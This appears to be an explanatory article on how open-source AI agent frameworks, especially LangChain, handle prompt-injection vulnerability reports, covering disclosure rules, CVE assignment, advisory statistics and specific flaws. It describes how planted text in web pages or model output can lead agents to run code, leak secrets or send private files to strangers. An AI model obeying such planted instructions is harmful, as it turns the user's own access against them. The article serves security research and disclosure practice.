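# How open-source AI agent projects handle reports of prompt injection

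## Prompt injection and the path of a security report

An agent framework is software that lets a large language model act through tools such as a shell, a browser or a mail account. The term covers both toolkits for building agents and finished agents that people install and run. The model itself only produces text. The framework sends it the user's request, runs any tool the model's reply calls for, returns the result to the model, and repeats until the task ends. The agent often has access to its user's files, passwords and accounts while it reads material that strangers wrote. Many frameworks are open source, so anyone can read the code and propose changes. A project's maintainers decide which changes to accept and respond to reports of security flaws.

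Prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions, although the person it works for did not intend it that way. In the indirect form, the text is in material the agent reads, such as a web page, a file, or the title of an issue (an entry in a project's public list of bugs and requests). Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes, and the page's owner has included a request that any AI reading it end its summary with a joke about cucumbers. The agent adds the joke. This does no harm, but someone other than the user has decided part of what the agent did. If the same agent can open private files and send mail, a line on a web page could lead it to send those files to a stranger, which security researchers call exfiltration.

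The term "prompt injection" is older than most AI agents. The software developer Simon Willison proposed it on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of a language model following instructions in a text instead of translating it. Willison compared the problem to SQL injection, a long-known flaw in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command, where it becomes part of the command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data separately, and Willison hoped that language models might one day accept instructions and data through separate channels too. On 16 September, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison admitted to having no reliable defence. In an April 2023 update to the original post, Willison judged that separate channels would be extremely difficult, if not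 impossible, to build on the models of the time.

In those early cases the attacker was usually the person typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. They planted text where an application would later retrieve it, and so reached other people's sessions without any access to them. One target was the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, which could read whatever page the user had open. Text on the page steered the model even when it was hidden from the user. They also foresaw personal assistants that read mail, hold private data and send messages, as many agents now do.

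### Why the flaw is hard to assign

A conventional security report identifies a flaw in a specific part of the code, which developers can then fix, but prompt injection often can't be traced to one part. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that a model receives its developer's instructions and untrusted text as one stream and predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Developers can mark untrusted passages or train the model to favour certain instructions, but the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from other text. David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them, and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the problem completely. David C therefore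 advises developers to use ordinary code to limit what the system can do after it has read untrusted text. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

A maintainer can therefore reasonably ask whose defect a given report describes. If an agent emails out a private file after reading a hostile page, the company that trained the model could have made it better at ignoring such text. The framework could have required the user's confirmation before sending anything, and the user may have turned that confirmation off. Each of them had a chance to prevent the loss, so the maintainer's question isn't necessarily an attempt to evade the report.

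Still, the framework usually bears some responsibility, because its developers choose which tools run without approval and where the trust boundaries lie. A trust boundary is a point in a system where the software must check whatever crosses it, since the source may be hostile. Many reports also combine prompt injection with an ordinary bug, such as passing the model's output to a shell unchecked. The injection gives an attacker a way in, and the bug lets them do damage. A maintainer can fix the bug without solving prompt injection. That may be part of why *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found conventional weaknesses and no distinct new one in the published advisories it examined.

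The standard catalogues reflect the same uncertainty. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which sorts coding weaknesses by type, has an entry for prompt injection. CIRCL's *CWE 1427*, a copy of that entry kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, states that a model often cannot distinguish malicious language in a prompt from the rest. Yet CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page lists only 29 vulnerability records that cite the entry, the latest from November 2026. The number is probably low partly because some records are classified under the ordinary bug and mention the injection only in the description.

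Whether a flaw gets a CVE, an identifier in the public international list of known software flaws, depends on a more detailed set of tests. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, bind the organisations that hand out the identifiers. The programme's definition of a vulnerability includes any behaviour that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy", so the answer turns partly on what protection a product promised. Several of the rules bear directly on agents:

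- A numbering authority must not accept or refuse a case solely because the technology is AI.
- Insecure default settings should normally count as vulnerabilities. Well-documented changes that an authorised user makes to the defaults should not. An agent that runs commands without asking, fresh from installation, is therefore in a weaker position than one whose user turned the question off.
- Getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique should not count by itself, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. Someone who merely slips text past a prompt-injection filter may have nothing to register.
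- An authority that cannot decide after a good-faith effort should lean towards assigning an identifier.

These rules leave a lot to judgment, and the programme knew that prompt injection needed more guidance. The CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft playbook on when such flaws should receive identifiers, according to its minutes of 1 October 2025. The working group behind the draft held that most issues arise in the applications, not the models. That view gives little support to a framework that refers every report to the model's maker.

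### From report to identifier

A researcher who finds a way for a web page to make an open-source agent send out private files would first look in the project's GitHub repository for its security policy, usually a file named SECURITY.md. The policy gives the address for reports and often lists the kinds of report that are out of scope, meaning that the project will not treat them as vulnerabilities. Many projects lack the file. In *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects*, Kanaji, Reid and colleagues (2025) found that 79.5% of 711 sampled public issues about SECURITY.md were requests to add one. If a project has no policy, GitHub's *Coordinated disclosure of security vulnerabilities* recommends opening a public issue that asks for a security contact but gives no details of the flaw.

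The researcher now has to choose between a private report and a public issue. GitHub has offered a private channel since November 2022, which maintainers could choose to turn on (*Privately report vulnerabilities to repository maintainers*, 2022). By default, according to GitHub's *Privately reporting a security vulnerability*, the form requires a summary, details, a proof of concept and a statement of impact, and the project's policy appears above it. A repository accepts up to ten private reports a day unless its maintainers change the limit. *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (Kancharoendee, Phichitphanphong and colleagues, 2025) examined 679 projects and found that email was still the main channel and that some contributors published flaws openly although the maintainers had asked for privacy.

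Maintainers next triage the report, which means first sorting it as valid, duplicate, invalid or out of scope. GitHub's *Managing privately reported security vulnerabilities* gives them three choices: accept the report as a draft advisory, ask the reporter for more information, or close it, preferably with a comment explaining why they see no security risk. Accepting a report does not make it public. Participants at a CVE Program (2026) forum in July named triage as the main bottleneck in the process and complained of findings that ignore a product's trust model.

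If the maintainers accept the report, someone writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer reviews and merges. Doing this in public would alert attackers, so GitHub lets the maintainers and the reporter work in a temporary private copy of the code. In a community discussion of its advisory tools, GitHub acknowledged that a project's automated tests could not run in these private copies, and one maintainer gave that as the reason for not using them. The merged fix protects users only after the project publishes it in a release, a new numbered version, and they install that version.

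The maintainers can then publish the security advisory, a notice that describes the flaw, its severity and the affected versions. On GitHub, the advisory has a GHSA number, and GitHub may use it to alert projects that depend on the software. According to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*, maintainers can publish an advisory without a fix, but they should say clearly if they don't plan one and suggest what users can do instead.

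A CVE is a further, optional step. GitHub is one of more than 530 authorities that can assign CVE identifiers (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), and it usually reviews a maintainer's request within 72 hours. Because the identifier refers to the flaw itself, a CVE can exist even when no fix is expected. It can also exist against the maintainers' wishes. The authority closest to the product gets the first chance to assign one. If the flaw is already public and that authority refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a higher body in the CVE Program must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does, direct another authority to assign the identifier. If the flaw is still private, a researcher who is told there is "no vulnerability" has to go through dispute resolution. This difference gives researchers whose reports are declined some reason to publish.

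### Coordinated and full disclosure

Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports a flaw privately and publishes only after a fix or an agreed delay, often 90 days. Full disclosure means publishing before a fix exists. Supporters of waiting argue that it keeps attackers from learning of the flaw before users can protect themselves. Critics object that users keep running vulnerable software without knowing it, and that a project under no public pressure may never act. GitHub favours waiting but accepts publication when maintainers have not replied or have asked for too long a delay.

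Prompt injection strains coordinated disclosure, which assumes there will be a date for the fix. A project that regards the behaviour as intended has no fix to schedule. Some researchers will treat a refusal as permission to publish, since the maintainers have told them there is no vulnerability. Others will hold back because users are exposed whether or not the maintainers call the behaviour a vulnerability.

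### Five outcomes

A report can end in one of five ways, which differ in what the project does and how much an outsider can later find.

| Outcome | What the maintainers do | What outsiders can find |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed with an advisory | Change the software and publish a notice of the flaw | The advisory, the release and sometimes a CVE |
| Fixed without an advisory | Change the software and publish no notice | The code change, which may not mention security |
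| Documented as a known risk | Keep the behaviour and warn users about it | The warning, but not always the report behind it |
| Declined | Close the report as out of scope or as by design, meaning that the behaviour is intentional or already in the documentation | A closed issue if the report was public |
| Unanswered | Give no substantive reply | An open issue if the report was public |

These outcomes can overlap. A project may decline a report and add a warning to its manual the same day, or ignore a report for months and then fix the flaw within days of its publication. The outcome also does not show who was right, because a project can decline a valid report as well as an invalid one.

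*Fixseeker* (2025) describes silent fixing, in which developers commit a fix without indicating that it concerns security, and notes that disclosure guidelines recommend wording commits this way. A quiet commit may therefore be the first step in an orderly disclosure, with the advisory to follow after the release. If no advisory follows, people who depend on the software get no alert and may see no reason to update. GitHub's *What to do when you receive a vulnerability report* says maintainers can patch some minor, contained issues quietly, but its general guidance on disclosure says the release notes should name the vulnerability. Researchers also differ on what counts as a silent fix. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), a study of Java packages, counts a fix as transparent if a public issue or pull request contains information about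 the vulnerability, so a fix that began with a public issue would qualify even if no advisory ever appeared.

### What the public record hides

Private reports that maintainers decline or never answer usually leave no public trace unless the reporter publishes them. In GitHub's discussion of its advisory tools, one maintainer asked for a way to turn wrongly classified private reports into ordinary public issues, partly because they might still contain something useful. Outsiders can't use published advisories to calculate what share of reports a project fixes, because they don't know how many it received.

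Public refusals are unlikely to be typical. A researcher who accepts a maintainer's explanation has little reason to write about it, so the public cases are disproportionately disputes, often described by the researcher. The maintainers' side may be missing even from the researcher's copy of the exchange, because people with write access to a project can leave confidential comments on GitHub that the researcher never sees.

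When maintainers publish an advisory, the public can see its current text and credits, but only collaborators can see the discussion behind it, according to GitHub. Outsiders therefore often can't tell how long a project took to reply unless one of the parties releases a timeline. A project with no advisories may have received no reports, or it may have received dozens and closed them all privately.

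## What 295 published advisories show

For *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Fariha Tanjim Shifat and colleagues searched GitHub's advisory database for advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mentioned language models. Their keywords included general terms such as "llm" and "embeddings", the names of model makers and agent frameworks, and terms for the databases that models retrieve documents from. The search returned 295 advisories covering 133 software packages.

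The researchers read each package's documentation and sorted the packages into three groups, because a keyword match doesn't show that a package has much to do with language models. They called a package LLM-associated if it would lose its purpose without a language model. This group has 84 packages, including the agent-building toolkit LangChain, and accounts for 226 advisories. Another 16 packages, such as the workflow tool n8n, work without a model but are often used alongside one, and they account for 34 advisories. The remaining 33 packages, with 35 advisories, had little or no connection to language models. The researchers then drew 100 advisories at random from the 260 in the first two groups for closer study.

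About one match in eight was therefore irrelevant, and other keywords do much worse. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) looked for flaws in software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. The search found 119 CVE records, and the study kept 24. Most of the others used "MCP" to mean something else, such as chip packaging or a Linux driver. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) made almost the same search at about the same time and got 116 records. It kept 35 flaws in MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to a model, whereas the first study kept only 11 in servers. The first study also dropped incomplete and unconfirmed records, which may explain some of the gap. Two published totals may therefore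 differ only because the records were filtered differently.

### Code weaknesses and model risks

The CWE labels on an advisory identify the mistake in the code. Shifat and colleagues found 99 different CWE types across the 295 advisories. The most frequent, with 24 occurrences, was code injection, in which a program runs an attacker's text as code. Command injection, in which the text becomes part of an operating system command, appeared under two closely related entries, 22 times under one and 19 under the other. Unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds stored data in a way that can let the data run code, also appeared 22 times. Programmers knew about all of these weaknesses long before language models existed. The CWE entry for prompt injection is not among the ten most frequent.

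A search of these labels for prompt injection would miss GitHub's *GHSA-3CH2-JXXC-V4XF* (2025), a September advisory about a starter kit for building MCP servers. Planted text can lead the model to call one of the server's tools with a malicious value, which the server then passes unchecked to the operating system. The advisory's text mentions prompt injection as a route, but both of its labels are for command injection. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, has a shorter record of the same flaw, *CVE-2025-54994* (2025), which gives a severity of 9.3 out of 10, has one command-injection label and doesn't mention prompt injection. The classification makes sense for the maintainer, because the repair is to handle the command safely. Version 0.0.13 contains a fix.

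The researchers therefore added a second set of labels, from the *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2025*. OWASP is a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. Its list describes how a system that contains a model becomes exposed, so an advisory can have a CWE label for the defect and OWASP labels for the route to it.

Two annotators independently assigned one or more OWASP categories to each of the 100 sampled advisories. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.76. Kappa is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to rare categories, was 0.95. The annotators then resolved their disagreements by discussion.

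| OWASP category | What it covers | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Compromised models, data, tools or dependencies | 44 |
| Excessive agency | Too much autonomy or permission for the model | 20 |
| Prompt injection | Input that manipulates the model's behaviour | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Exposure of private or confidential data | 17 |
| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use that exhausts resources or money | 17 |
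| Improper output handling | Use of the model's output without checks | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | Tampering with training or retrieval data | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the numerical representations used for retrieval | 1 |
| System prompt leakage | Exposure of the developer's instructions to the model | 0 |
| Misinformation | False output that looks credible | 0 |

The numbers add up to more than 100 because 37 advisories have several labels. The annotators used the supply-chain category for ordinary defects in components that other language-model software relies on, as well as for tampered packages, so not all 44 advisories in it involve tampering. The category occurs with 37 different CWE types.

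Of the 18 prompt-injection advisories, 13 are also labelled with improper output handling, excessive agency or both. Each of these labels appears on 10 of the advisories, and 7 have both. This fits the pattern described earlier, of an injection combined with an ordinary bug. It may also reflect what maintainers are willing to publish, since a bug in their own code gives them something definite to fix and announce.

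### Are there really no new weaknesses?

Shifat and colleagues found no evidence of "new implementation-level weakness classes" specific to language models. This is useful to maintainers because it means existing tools for finding injection bugs remain relevant. But the study counted labels from an existing catalogue, so it couldn't have revealed a class of weakness that the catalogue lacks.

The CWE labels are also unreliable. Shen, Dai and colleagues, in *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, collected 221 flaws in 50 popular agent applications and found that some labels were wrong and others missing. One code-injection flaw had the label for missing authorization. They re-sorted all 221 flaws into 14 broader types.

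A more serious problem is that an advisory exists only if someone, usually a maintainer or a CVE authority, accepted the report. If an agent obeys a hostile web page and misuses a tool that works as its developers intended, the maintainers may well close the report as by design, and the case never enters the sample. The flaws that fit the existing categories worst are probably also the least likely to get an advisory. Shi and colleagues give a rough idea of how many flaws advisories miss even among those that fit well. Of the 53 flaws they studied in MCP servers, 35 came from CVE records, and they found the other 18, about a third, only by reading public issues.

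Advisories also have no field for the model's part in an attack. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to determine it by hand for 2,888 flaws in 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. Five researchers traced how an attacker's input would reach the vulnerable operation. They found that the attack needed a language model for only 41 flaws, or 1.4%. Ma's team reports a similarly low share, 11 of 1,229, for an earlier dataset.

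These shares aren't directly comparable with the figure of 18 prompt-injection advisories out of 100, because the studies used different criteria. Shifat's annotators could apply the label wherever manipulation of the model was part of the attack scenario. Ma and colleagues applied a much stricter test, counting a flaw only if the attack could not work without the model and leaving out doubtful cases. Attackers can exploit many MCP server flaws directly, with no model involved, as He and colleagues point out.

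The results also depend on which software is sampled. In the 50 agent applications that Shen and colleagues examined, 52 of the 221 flaws (24%) arose because the application passed the model's output to a tool without proper filtering. The share of flaws that involve a model thus appears to be higher in agents than in AI software generally, but the definitions differ, so the shares can't be compared exactly.

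Ma's 41 cases partly support Shifat's conclusion. About two thirds have CWE labels for injection or code execution, so the record usually shows a familiar programming mistake even when the attack depends on a model. Ma and colleagues still object to treating these as just conventional bugs, because the labels don't distinguish a model that writes a harmful database query from one that picks the wrong tool. The claim of "no new weakness classes" is fairly convincing for defects that maintainers accept and repair, but much less so for everything that people report.

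### How many flaws projects fix, and how quickly

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* also groups the advisories by package registry (the service through which developers distribute their code) and by whether a fix existed when the researchers collected the data.

| Registry | Resolved | Unresolved | Share resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI (Python) | 132 | 30 | 81% |
| npm (JavaScript) | 78 | 18 | 81% |
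| Go | 12 | 10 | 55% |
| Packagist, crates.io and Maven | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| Total | 237 | 59 | 80% |

The entries add up to 296, one more than the number of advisories, perhaps because one advisory affects packages in two registries. With either total, about four in five had a fix. This doesn't measure how many reports lead to a fix, since many maintainers publish an advisory only once they have a fix. The figures also include the 35 advisories for unrelated packages. They don't separate out prompt injection, so they can't show whether projects fix it less often than other flaws.

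Shi and colleagues found a similar share in a sample that included public issues. Maintainers had fixed 41 of the 53 MCP server flaws, or 77%. The study sorts their reactions using categories from Shen and colleagues, who treat a fix within 60 days as high priority. 33 fixes were high priority and 8 were low priority. Maintainers had acknowledged another 9 flaws without fixing them. The last 3 fell under "no response", which Shen and colleagues define to include reports that developers disputed.

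The average fix took 37.3 days. Flaws without a fix had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended. Both figures are measured from the first public report, so they exclude any time a private report spent waiting for an answer.

Projects seem to answer public issues in general less reliably. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026), a study of agent projects linked to blockchains, covers 376 issues, not all of them about security. Of these, 205 (55%) received a substantive response, 82 received only administrative action and 78 had no visible response. Of the security issues, 55 received a substantive response and 36 an administrative one. Shi's sample probably looks better partly because the researchers had already discarded issues they did not consider valid.

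Of the 41 fixes in Shi's study, 4 left the flaw exploitable. For example, when the maintainers of one MCP server restricted which web addresses it could fetch, a user pointed out that the new check was minimal and easy to bypass. The fixes were also fairly large, with an average of 204 changed lines across three or four files.

AI tools struggle with such repairs as well. Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of repair agents and models on their collection, and the success rate averaged 10.8% lower than on conventional flaws. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed the security tests or the functional tests but not both. It is hard to block the attack without breaking the feature, and human maintainers face the same trade-off when an agent's main selling point is that it runs code or commands.

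A fix also has to reach the projects that depend on the repaired package. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) found pull requests related to vulnerabilities in only 9 of 52 language-model projects. According to the paper, this suggests that few projects actively deal with security problems. That may be too harsh, because a project can update a package without mentioning the flaw. The fixes themselves can also be late, as 28% of the fixed package versions came out after the flaw was public, with a median delay of 25 days.

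### Delays in GitHub's review

Many developers learn of a flaw through Dependabot, GitHub's automatic alert service, which relies on advisories that GitHub has checked and linked to the affected versions of a package. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) examined 288,604 advisories up to August 2025 and found that GitHub had reviewed 8.2%. Many of the rest concern software outside the registries that GitHub supports, so they are not simply a backlog. That software could include agents that people install as desktop applications.

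The median time from the release of a patch to GitHub's review of the advisory is 2 days if the maintainers first publish the advisory in their own GitHub repository, and 28 days if it first appears in the US National Vulnerability Database. Projects that publish their own advisories are also more likely to have a security policy (69% compared with 40%).

Segal and colleagues model the process as a queue. The average time from patch to review is

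T = 1/(μ₁ − λ) + p/μ₂

where λ is the number of advisories that arrive each day, μ₁ is the number GitHub can review each day, p is the share that goes through the national database first, and 1/μ₂ is the average extra delay on that route. With the values they fitted (λ = 3.413, μ₁ = 3.433, p = 0.474 and μ₂ = 0.006), T is about 129 days. The average is far above the medians because some advisories wait for years. If only 10% of advisories went through the national database, T would fall to about 67 days.

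The fitted review capacity is barely higher than the arrival rate. The formula's first term grows without limit as the two approach each other, so even a modest increase in arrivals would sharply lengthen the wait. The researchers chose μ₁ to match the observed delays and did not measure GitHub's staffing, but events in 2026 are consistent with the model. A follow-up study, *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026), counted 10,492 reviewed advisories in the first nine months of the year, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. The personal agent OpenClaw was the largest contributor, but its 629 advisories, most of them later than Shifat's sample, were only 6% of the total.

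For advisories that maintainers published themselves in January 2026, the median wait for GitHub's review was 0.4 days. By May it had grown to 5.7 days, and by September to 41.4. The September figure leaves out advisories still waiting for review. Segal and colleagues suggest that AI coding agents may be producing changes faster than people can check them, but they did not test this. They found signs of coding agents in the fixes for 4.1% of the 2026 advisories, and GitHub reviewed those advisories no faster than the rest.

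A project can release its fix and its advisory on the same day and still wait six weeks for GitHub to review the advisory, so the longer waits don't mean that maintainers had become slower. During that time, Dependabot doesn't alert the developers who depend on the package. The delay also affects research. Shifat's sample ends in January 2026, when the typical wait was still less than half a day, but a similar search of the reviewed database in September would have missed many flaws that maintainers had announced over the summer.

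## LangChain: from an early public issue to a paid report

LangChain is an open-source library for connecting language models to databases, web services and other software. Developers build their own applications on it, so a flaw in the library can affect programs that its maintainers have never seen. Cyata (2025), a company that sells security tools for AI agents, put total downloads at about 847 million in late December 2025, a count that includes repeat and automated installations. LangChain's maintainers have handled reports involving prompt injection since January 2023, and both the reports and the maintainers' responses have changed over that time.

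### A calculator that ran Python

One early LangChain component answered mathematical questions asked in ordinary language. The model wrote a short Python program to work out the answer, and LangChain ran it. The developers had put the question in a template about mathematics, but nothing restricted the model to that subject. Anyone whose text reached the model could get it to write a different program, which LangChain would also run.

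Several people found the flaw independently. According to NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection*, an outsider described it in a public GitHub issue on 30 January 2023, and two more disclosures followed on 13 and 17 February. NVIDIA's AI red team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, had also found it. At the end of March, the team requested a CVE because of the flaw's severity and LangChain's "lack of immediate mitigation".

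MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the CVE list, published *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) on 5 April, 65 days after the first issue. It described the flaw as prompt injection that could execute arbitrary code. The record cites issues 814 and 1026 and pull request 1119, which are probably the three disclosures in NVIDIA's timeline. The flaw's severity score was 9.8 out of 10.

Contributors had been trying to repair it in the meantime. *Who's Verifying the Verifier*, from Consumer Reports, gives Include Security's account of these attempts. The firm was examining an application that Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, had built with LangChain. In pull request 1119, the contributor zachschillaci27 proposed a patch that stopped some of the attacks in the original issue, but fellow developers pointed out that it left others open. They then discussed restricted versions of Python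 and various kinds of sandbox (isolated environments that limit what a program can reach), but did not settle on a solution.

The maintainers eventually replaced the Python interpreter in the maths component with numexpr, a library that evaluates numerical expressions. The model was no better at resisting planted text, but its output was now supposed to be evaluated only as arithmetic. NVIDIA gives 0.0.141 as the first repaired version, while the vulnerability database Safety gives 0.0.142. The repair was incomplete because, according to *PYSEC-2023-162* (2023), a 1 September entry in the OSV vulnerability database, numexpr's evaluation function could itself run an attacker's code. LangChain 0.0.308 fixed this.

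After discussion died down, a bot closed issue 1026 and two newer issues about the same danger in other components. Include Security complained that the bot had ended all three efforts without a solution. That is overstated for issue 1026, since the maths component did get a fix, but fair for the other two. No maintainer had rejected those two, but in the issue list they look the same as issues a maintainer had declined.

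### Moving the dangerous parts

The calculator was fairly easy to restrict because it only needed to calculate. Other components were designed to run what the model wrote. Some ran Python to analyse tables of data, and their documentation already warned that the code could be harmful. On 20 April 2023, NVIDIA reported flaws in two more components. One passed the model's queries to a database, and the other could make the application's server contact addresses chosen by an attacker. Both were still exploitable in version 0.0.193.

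LangChain responded by moving components with CVEs into a separate package, langchain_experimental. The project's founder, Harrison Chase (2023), began the move on 21 July with the code change *remove CVEs*, in which he promised "Zero changes to functionality". Users had a week to adapt before LangChain removed the components from the main package. In the public discussion of the plan, LangChain said the goal was "a more lean core package with no security vulnerabilities".

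LangChain (2023) announced the result on 31 July under the heading "Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental". It warned that a model's output may be unsafe to pass to other software because the model has made a mistake or someone has used prompt injection. It also thanked NVIDIA's Rich Harang and colleagues. NVIDIA then published its findings with LangChain's approval, citing as one reason that the affected components had been removed from the main package.

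The move had merits as a warning. Developers who wanted the risky components now had to install a package with "experimental" in its name, and everyone else no longer had them. The maintainers accepted that the change would break existing applications, and they continued to maintain the code after moving it. OSV's *LangChain Experimental vulnerable to arbitrary code execution* (2026) describes CVE-2024-27444, a 2024 flaw that let an attacker get around an earlier fix to one of the components that run Python. Version 0.0.52 of the experimental package fixes the flaw.

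For developers who still needed the components, though, the danger remained the same. One of them wrote in LangChain's discussion that the database component would no longer load. This developer had already tried loading it from the experimental package instead, treating the maintainers' warning as an error to work around.

The vulnerability databases left out the warning. When Include Security looked into the data-analysis component that Consumer Reports was using, it found CVE-2023-39659 in the US National Vulnerability Database, with a recommendation to upgrade to version 0.0.325 or later. Snyk, a security company with its own database, gave similar advice. But the maintainers had only moved the code to the experimental directory, where it was still exploitable. The related pull request had "Deprecate" in its title, which normally means a step towards retiring the code. Consumer Reports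 does not allege bad faith, and the maintainers did not write the database entries. But a flaw can evidently count as fixed because the vulnerable code has moved to another package, so figures for the share of flaws that projects resolve may be somewhat too high.

The label also affected which reports the project would pay for. In 2024 LangChain began sending reporters to the bounty platform huntr. Under LangChain's *Updated security policy*, reports about the experimental package earned no bounty and would only be marked "interesting or waste of time" and published. Tools were also ineligible because LangChain considered developers responsible for the security of their own tools. Code that already had a security notice in its documentation would probably not qualify either, so the maintainers could remove the reward for reporting a risk by documenting it.

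LangChain's documentation still had the "waste of time" wording in October 2025. A later, stricter version, which LangChain replaced in early 2026, described the experimental package as "not in scope for security reports".

That exclusion is harder to defend than the earlier one. A project can reasonably decline to pay for reports that a component designed to run code can do so. But a package with intentionally dangerous features can also contain ordinary mistakes, and a policy that refuses every report about the package excludes those too. In CVE-2024-27444, for example, a restriction did not work, and users needed the maintainers to fix it. The project first used the experimental label to warn users, but within about two and a half years it was also using the label to reject reports.

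### Fifty reports on huntr

Unusually, huntr lists both accepted and declined reports about LangChain. Its LangChain page has 50 reports dated between January 2024 and July 2025, with the following outcomes.

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Informative | 15 |
| Received a CVE | 10 |
| Not applicable | 10 |
| Pending | 6 |
| Duplicate | 5 |
| Spam | 3 |
| Closed by the reporter | 1 |

On bounty platforms, "informative" usually means that a report contains something useful but doesn't require a fix. Nine of the ten reports with a CVE earned money. Seven reporters received $125 each and two received $20 each, for a total of $915.

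Four of the 50 titles describe an attack through the prompt. Only one of these reports led to a CVE, CVE-2024-8309, in which prompt injection led to database injection. Its finder received $125. The other three were closed as informative or not applicable, although the title of one mentions arbitrary code execution. The list doesn't include the reasons, so it doesn't show whether that report concerned a component that ran code by design.

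The exclusion of tools had at least one exception. In February 2024, a report about unrestricted server requests through LangChain's web-request tools was marked not applicable. In June 2025, a report about a similar problem in a web-request toolkit received a high severity rating and a CVE, though no bounty is listed.

### A flaw in the core

Yarden Porat of Cyata found a more serious problem in langchain-core, the package that the rest of LangChain depends on. Porat estimated that it had gone unnoticed for two and a half years, which would mean it was introduced around the time the maintainers were moving risky components out to make the core safe.

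LangChain often converts objects in a running program, such as messages, into text that it can store or send, and later rebuilds the objects from that text. It marks its own saved objects with a reserved label. The saving code did not neutralise this label when it appeared in ordinary data, so the program could mistake outside data for a genuine LangChain object when loading it again.

Prompt injection was one way to get such data into the program. A model's reply has fields besides its text, and planted instructions can influence them. Several common features of LangChain, including some for streaming and logging, saved these fields and loaded them again. The advisory listed 12 affected patterns of use. An attacker could obtain passwords and keys from the application's environment, or create objects that did something harmful as they loaded, such as sending a network request. Porat thought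 an attacker could run code under some conditions, but had not found a way to do it through loading alone.

The flaw has a severity score of 9.3. Its CWE label is unsafe deserialization, so a search for the prompt-injection label would miss it, as with the MCP starter kit.

Porat reported the flaw through huntr on 4 December 2025, and the maintainers acknowledged it the next day. GitHub reserved an identifier for the flaw on 22 December, according to GitHub's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025). The advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-C67J-W6G6-Q2CM* (2025), came out on 23 December, 19 days after the report, although Cyata's timeline gives the 24th. Versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81 of langchain-core contain the fix. Porat's report also led to an advisory for CVE-2025-68665, a closely related flaw in the JavaScript version. Cyata withheld a ready-made exploit to give users time to update, but expected huntr to publish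 one within a few months.

The maintainers changed some default settings as well as the faulty code. Previously, loading a saved object could read secrets from the application's environment unless a developer had disabled this. They turned this off by default. They also appear to have limited which objects loading could create. The old default list included classes from several companion packages, whereas *docs*, a proposed set of security documents from April by LangChain's John Kennedy (2026), gives a list named "core" as the default.

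LangChain awarded Porat $4,000, more than four times the combined value of the nine bounties on huntr's list. According to huntr, the project had never before paid more than $125 for a report.

This fix, like the calculator fix, needed a follow-up. GitLab's advisory database describes a later release that blocked another way for an attacker's data to get past the new safeguard.

### Why these reports led to repairs

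How the maintainers responded to a flaw probably depended less on its severity than on whether they could fix it without losing the feature. In the calculator and the loading code, they could identify a part of their own software that gave the model's output more power than the task required, and remove that power. A calculator doesn't need general-purpose Python, and a program has no reason to treat untrusted text as one of its own saved objects. But the data-analysis agents needed to run Python to do their work. A flaw there could be just as severe, but the maintainers moved the code and warned people about it.

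This explanation fits the outcomes, but the maintainers did not state it as their rule at the time. It also doesn't explain the difference in speed. The calculator flaw went unrepaired for at least two months after the first public report, while Porat's private report led to a repair in less than three weeks. Porat had a private channel and reported a well-defined bug in the most important package. In early 2023, LangChain was also only a few months old, and developers were still working out how to contain model-written code. Two cases are not enough to separate these causes.

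*LangDrained* (2026), Vladimir Tokarev's report for the security company Cyera, also describes three ordinary software flaws in LangChain and its sister framework LangGraph. Tokarev argues that the biggest threat to companies' AI data may come from old attack techniques against the code that connects a model to their systems, more than from clever prompts.

### The policy in 2026

LangChain has since written the distinction between injection and its own bugs into its security policy, in two steps.

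| Policy | Experimental package | Prompt injection | Rewards for open-source flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to at least October 2025 | No bounty | No separate rule in LangChain's own list | Bounties through huntr |
| Text replaced in early 2026 | Out of scope for all reports | No separate rule | Occasional bounties for core packages and popular integrations |
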